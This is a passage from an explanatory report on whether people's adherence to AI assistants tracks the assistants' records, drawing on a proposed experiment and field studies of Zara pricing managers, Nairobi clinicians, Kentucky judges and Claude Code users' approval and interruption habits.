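| 10,000 | 8.8 | 16.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 13.4 | 16.7 | 1.4 |
| No end | No limit | 16.7 | 1.4 |

At a learning rate of 0.03, the engineer follows more recommendations than under the counting rule until the run reaches about 26 million. But forgetting helps only an assistant that changes what it recommends, and she doesn't follow nearly enough recommendations under either rule to make the algorithm change. If the algorithm plans for a million rounds, an option keeps the highest possible score until she has tried it at least 55 times. If schedules A and B have each had 20 tries when the run begins, about 17 more between them leave both scores at the maximum, so the algorithm keeps recommending A and B.

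### An experiment that would separate the models

To find out which model fits people best, researchers need an experiment that records each decision to follow or depart from advice, and that varies the advice's accuracy independently of how often it agrees with people's own judgments. In most experiments, more accurate advice also agrees with people more often, because people are usually right.

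Suppose a participant makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, hard enough that she gets half of them right on her own. She answers first, sees the assistant's recommendation, decides again, and then learns the right answer. Because the experimenters know both her first answer and the right one, they can choose the recommendations to simulate any of the four assistants in the table. The second assistant, for example, is right on 45 of the 50 cases where her first answer is wrong, but on only 25 of the 50 where it is right.

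| Assistant is right | Assistant agrees with her first answer | Trust if accuracy drives it | Trust if agreement drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Every participant would then receive the same 20 recommendations, all of which contradict her first answer. If she follows with a probability equal to her trust, the table also gives her expected rate of switching. The two explanations predict different rates for the second and third assistants. If her chance of following is fixed, her expected rate is the same for all four. Over 20 decisions, one person's rate typically varies by about 10 points by chance, much less than a gap of 40 points.

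Varying the order of the recommendations would show how much weight she gives older evidence. If 50 recommendations lower her trust and 50 raise it, the counting rule puts her final trust at 50% whichever set comes first. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 puts it at 81% if the recommendations that lower trust come first and 19% if they come last.

Three more changes would test the remaining columns of the comparison:

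- Hide the outcome whenever a participant rejects the advice. This makes no difference in the bandit model, but slows learning in models where trust depends on outcomes.
- Record her confidence in each first answer. If self-confidence matters, she should switch less when she is surer, even when her trust is the same.
- Tell her that some recommendations are experiments for the benefit of later users. A self-interested participant would reject those and go on following the others, while in the bandit model unwelcome experiments would reduce her adherence to everything.

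The series has to be long because ten outcomes were too few for Biswas and colleagues to identify most learning rules reliably. They recommend longer experiments and a model that estimates belief, reporting and delegation together. Before recruiting participants, researchers could run the same kind of simulation to check that 100 decisions are enough to tell these models apart. They could also ask only half the participants to report their beliefs, in case repeated questions change how people behave.

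A model may need to separate agreement with a recommendation from agreement with the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose between AI advisers that match them in the decision they recommend or in the values behind it. It covers personal and moral advice, which may have no correct answer, so it cannot compare agreement with accuracy. But an engineer might well lose trust in an assistant that recommends her favourite schedule for a reason she thinks is foolish, and a trust set that lists only schedules would count that recommendation as a success.

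## Does adherence follow an assistant's record in real workplaces?

Experimenters can choose how accurate an assistant is and whether participants see the outcomes. In a workplace, both depend on the job, and many other things change at the same time. But field studies can show how people behave after hundreds of recommendations, which a one-hour experiment cannot.

Few researchers have followed adherence long enough to see whether it changes with an assistant's record. A 2026 review, *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, covers 50 studies, but only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A single rate from each hospital does not show whether clinicians became more or less willing to follow the advice. The better evidence comes from a fashion retailer, a chain of clinics, courtrooms and a coding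 tool.

### Adherence that rose without a visible record

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, followed managers at the retailer Zara through seven clearance sales over three and a half years. Each week of a sale, a system forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. One manager per country set the final prices. Managers in countries where Zara owned the stores had to use the system but could override its recommendations, while franchise managers could ignore it.

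Zara expected managers to follow its system's price recommendations because a pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% and managers' pay depended on the revenue they generated. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of Zara's own stores followed the recommendations 61.0% of the time and franchise managers 46.4%. They often cut a price that the system had recommended leaving alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was 19.9%.

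A manager could not tell if a recommendation had been right. Whether she followed the system's advice or cut a price against it, she saw only what the clothes earned at the price she chose, not what they would have earned at the other price. She therefore had no count of the system's successes and failures on which to base her belief about its reliability.

Zara then changed the display twice. In 2011 it began showing managers the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximise, and adherence did not detectably change. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores. The added figure helped managers judge their own performance but gave no information about how often the system had been right.

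Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the system least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this pattern could be chance, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. Zara also changed the display for everyone at once. Own-store managers were the comparison group, but they had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too, in which case the true effect was larger.

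Adherence also rose with experience in the statistical models, but the estimates vary widely. In the simplest model, each additional sale with the system was associated with 1.3 points more adherence, or about 8 points over six sales. Models that allow for lasting differences between countries and between sales give 27 to 42 points per sale, an increase that could not continue for more than a few sales. Those models can barely separate experience from the passage of time, because a manager's experience rises almost in step with the calendar. Average adherence was still below 70% after both changes.

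Clinicians in Kenya also began to follow an assistant more without getting a clear view of its accuracy. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The assistant, which used an OpenAI model, checked clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a red alert if it found a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alert but could leave their decisions unchanged.

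Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the others it ran in the background, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. In the first month, clinicians with the tool ended visits with a red alert unresolved only slightly less often than those who never saw the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good.

It then started coaching clinicians, told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against their colleagues', and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rate fell substantially. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. These cases gave clinicians some evidence about the tool, but because they were selected successes, they would also have raised trust in a much less accurate tool.

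Practical problems may have been a bigger obstacle than distrust in the first month. The software was slow when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so a patient might already have gone to collect her medicine when the alert appeared. Penda sped up the software and asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Both changes would make alerts easier to act on even if nobody's opinion of them had changed.

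The rate of unresolved alerts is also an imperfect measure of adherence because it falls when clinicians trigger fewer alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that these clinicians were learning to avoid the errors. If clinicians had resolved half of these alerts throughout, unresolved alerts would have fallen from 22.5% of visits to 17.5% without clinicians becoming any more willing to follow the tool.

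An earlier version of the tool gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use grew from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024, while the tool hardly changed. In interviews, clinicians said their confidence in it had grown over time. This pattern fits the calibrated-trust account better than anything in the later study, although training and encouragement from colleagues also helped increase use.

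But clinicians can ask for advice without following it. When Penda audited 100 of the early tool's responses, it rated 85 good or outstanding and none harmful, yet found many cases where clinicians had not acted on correct and useful advice. The logs that Obong'o and colleagues analysed also recorded the visit, the clinic and the date but not the clinician, so the increase could have come from individuals using the tool more often, from more people trying it, or from new staff replacing reluctant ones.

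### Judges who went back to their old ways

Adherence can also fade. Kentucky required judges to consider each defendant's risk score when deciding on pretrial release. The recommended default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the default about two thirds of the time.

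More than half of the small initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). Stevenson attributed the decline to judges "going back to their prior ways". In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found a similar decline in felony sentencing. Risk scores initially affected how long defendants spent in prison, but judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

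A judge sees little of a risk score's record. If she detains a defendant whom the score rated as low-risk, she cannot find out whether he would have reoffended. If she releases him, she may learn the outcome only if he is arrested again. Even then, one arrest does not show that the score was wrong, because some low-risk defendants will reoffend even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

The decline could still reflect distrust that judges learned from the failures they happened to hear about. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending in the sentencing cases, so judges who gave up on them were not clearly abandoning something that worked. But a judge would have had trouble seeing the scores' lack of effect from her own courtroom. A return to habit explains the decline equally well, even if judges learned nothing about the scores.

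The Kentucky trend is also in release rates, which can change for reasons other than adherence. For example, if police began arresting people for more serious offences, judges might release fewer of them while treating the scores the same way as before.

### From approving steps to monitoring

Software developers can see much more of an assistant's record because they can run its code to test whether it works. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could set it to approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

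Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

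Experienced users automatically approve the agent's actions more often than beginners do, which suggests more trust, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests less. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

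Suppose the engineer in the water plant uses such an agent to update the pump-control software, and supervises 100 turns in each of these ways:

| | Approving each step | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests she answers | 130 | 0 |
| Requests she rejects | 4 | 0 |
| Turns she interrupts | 5 | 9 |
| Total corrections | 9 | 9 |
| Share of requested actions approved | 97% | 100% |

The operator makes nine corrections either way, although her approval rate suggests that her trust has risen and her interruptions suggest that it has fallen. A researcher who recorded only one of these rates would report a change in adherence when the operator had changed only the point at which she intervenes.

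Rejecting a request prevents the action, but an interruption may come too late, which matters if the action cannot be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface appear irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An engineer whose agent can open valves would have more reason to keep approving each step.

Monitoring also becomes more attractive as tasks get longer. On the same interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step is impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Both explanations could hold even if people don't trust the agent more on difficult work.

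An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user distrusts the agent, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users might also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Their higher interruption rate is therefore only modest evidence that they are watching closely.

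### Habit or learned trust?

People may also approve an agent's actions without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the same agent's plans. A single level of trust in the agent could not predict both figures. Most requests are for routine commands, whereas a plan sets the direction of the work, so users have more to disagree with in a plan and more reason to read it.

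Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like fatigue or habit, but learned trust would also produce it. Someone who starts out thinking a request is 50% likely to be harmless, and applies the counting rule to 50 harmless requests, will believe the next is 98% likely to be harmless and may reasonably decide to read less carefully. Testers who clicked through requests quickly might also have reached their fiftieth sooner, so some of the decline may reflect differences between people. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything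 of their own.

To separate habit from learned trust, researchers need to see how operators respond when the assistant changes. An operator who ignores alerts because most of them were false should start responding again after seeing enough true ones, whereas one who dismisses them by habit may not notice the improvement. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the second pattern among clinicians, who override more than 90% of medication alerts in some hospitals, and warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true ones. The habit may have begun as a correct judgment about the alerts and continued after the evidence no longer supported it.

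Before the assistant arrived, Zara's managers used to cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they merged price groups to have fewer prices to set. Afterwards, they kept deviating from its recommendations in the same directions. For each extra week that the stock was likely to last, they were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommended price. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers were still trying to clear their stock, although the system's goal was revenue and their own pay was based on it.

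### Overrides that postpone a decision

Some overrides say little about trust because the operator has not yet rejected the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or 59.6%, and chose a reason from a list:

| Reason for overriding | Number of alerts |
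|---|---|
| Will measure the blood pressure again | 283 |
| Will review the patient's chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Other | 81 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |

In 88% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was to check something or talk to the patient first. A doctor who measured the blood pressure again and then prescribed the drug would have followed the advice a few minutes late, but the log would still show an override. But some doctors may have picked whichever reason dismissed the alert fastest. Researchers would need to check what the doctors prescribed afterwards to tell the difference.

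*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue or inattention. The review advises hospital managers to monitor how often staff override alerts, why they do so, and what happens to patients.

An overall rate can also hide people learning where an assistant goes wrong. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI said they had learned its typical errors through continued use. They said they rechecked the kinds of finding it often got wrong and moved faster through the rest. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe, and radiologists can develop it more easily because they can examine each image themselves. But the evidence comes from interviews, and people can wrongly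 believe they check the right cases.

### Which other explanations can the data exclude?

In each of the four main settings, people could have changed their behaviour for reasons other than trust learned from the assistant's record. The table marks an explanation as "open" if the data neither strongly support it nor make it unlikely.

| Other explanation | Zara: franchise adherence rose | Nairobi: clinicians left fewer alerts unresolved | Kentucky: effect of scores faded | Claude Code: automatic approval rose |
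|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Unlikely | Unlikely | Open | Open |
| Workload | Open | Unlikely | Open | Open |
| Incentives | Unlikely | Likely | Open | Open |
| Fear of blame | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Improvement in the assistant | Unlikely | Open | Open | Open |
| Departure of sceptics | Open | Unlikely | Open | Open |

Workload is unlikely to explain the Nairobi result because Penda assigned the tool at random, so a busy month or a change in the patients would have affected both groups of clinicians. But the group with the tool also got coaching, rankings, recognition and faster software at about the same time, and random assignment cannot separate their effects. Rankings and recognition give people a reason to act on alerts even if they doubt them. Kentucky's judges had no such reason, since The Intercept reports that nobody oversaw their use of the scores or penalised judges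 who ignored them.

Workload can raise or lower adherence, as it did in the laboratory. For each additional price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the system, whereas franchise managers were 1.5 points less likely. Zara's own managers seem to have coped with the extra work by going back to simple rules, and franchise managers by leaving more of it to the system. If adherence rises during a busy season, a company can't tell from the rate alone whether its staff trust the system more or have less time to question it.

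None of the datasets measures fear of blame. A judge may face public criticism if a defendant she releases commits a serious crime, but nobody can show that a defendant she detained would have behaved well. She might therefore overrule a low risk score that she believes. The same fear could make a clinician follow an alert she doubts, if she expects to have to explain ignoring it.

When an assistant improves, people may intervene less because they have fewer mistakes to correct, even if they don't trust it more. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The calibrated-trust account predicts this drop, but fewer mistakes could also explain it.

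Anthropic has some evidence that improvement is not the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45. They did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users were gradually giving the agent more freedom. But the rest of the product was improving daily, which would also produce a steady rise.

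The whole increase in automatic approval could come from sceptics leaving, even if no user ever changed. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, of whom 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 get tired of approving every step and leave, and everyone else stays, the rate doubles, as it did in Anthropic's data, because 20 of the remaining 50 users (40%) approve automatically.

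This is a serious possibility because the most experienced users were unusual. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. To rule out departures as an explanation, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th. It would also have to account for the default settings, which made everyone start by approving each step. Some of the people who switched to automatic approval may have wanted it all along and taken a while to find it.

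Later figures will be even harder to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make automatic review, in which a second AI system blocks actions that look risky, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Under this default, the agent acts without asking the user, even if she has never thought about whether to trust it.

None of these organisations varied how much of the assistant's record people could see, a comparison that would isolate learned trust. Penda could do this by sending a random half of its clinicians a monthly list of their own red alerts, with an independent doctor's verdict on each, and giving everyone the same coaching. If the tool was usually right and those clinicians came to follow it more than their colleagues did, the record would be the likely reason. The evidence would be stronger if they also followed it less in the areas where the doctor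 had judged it wrong.
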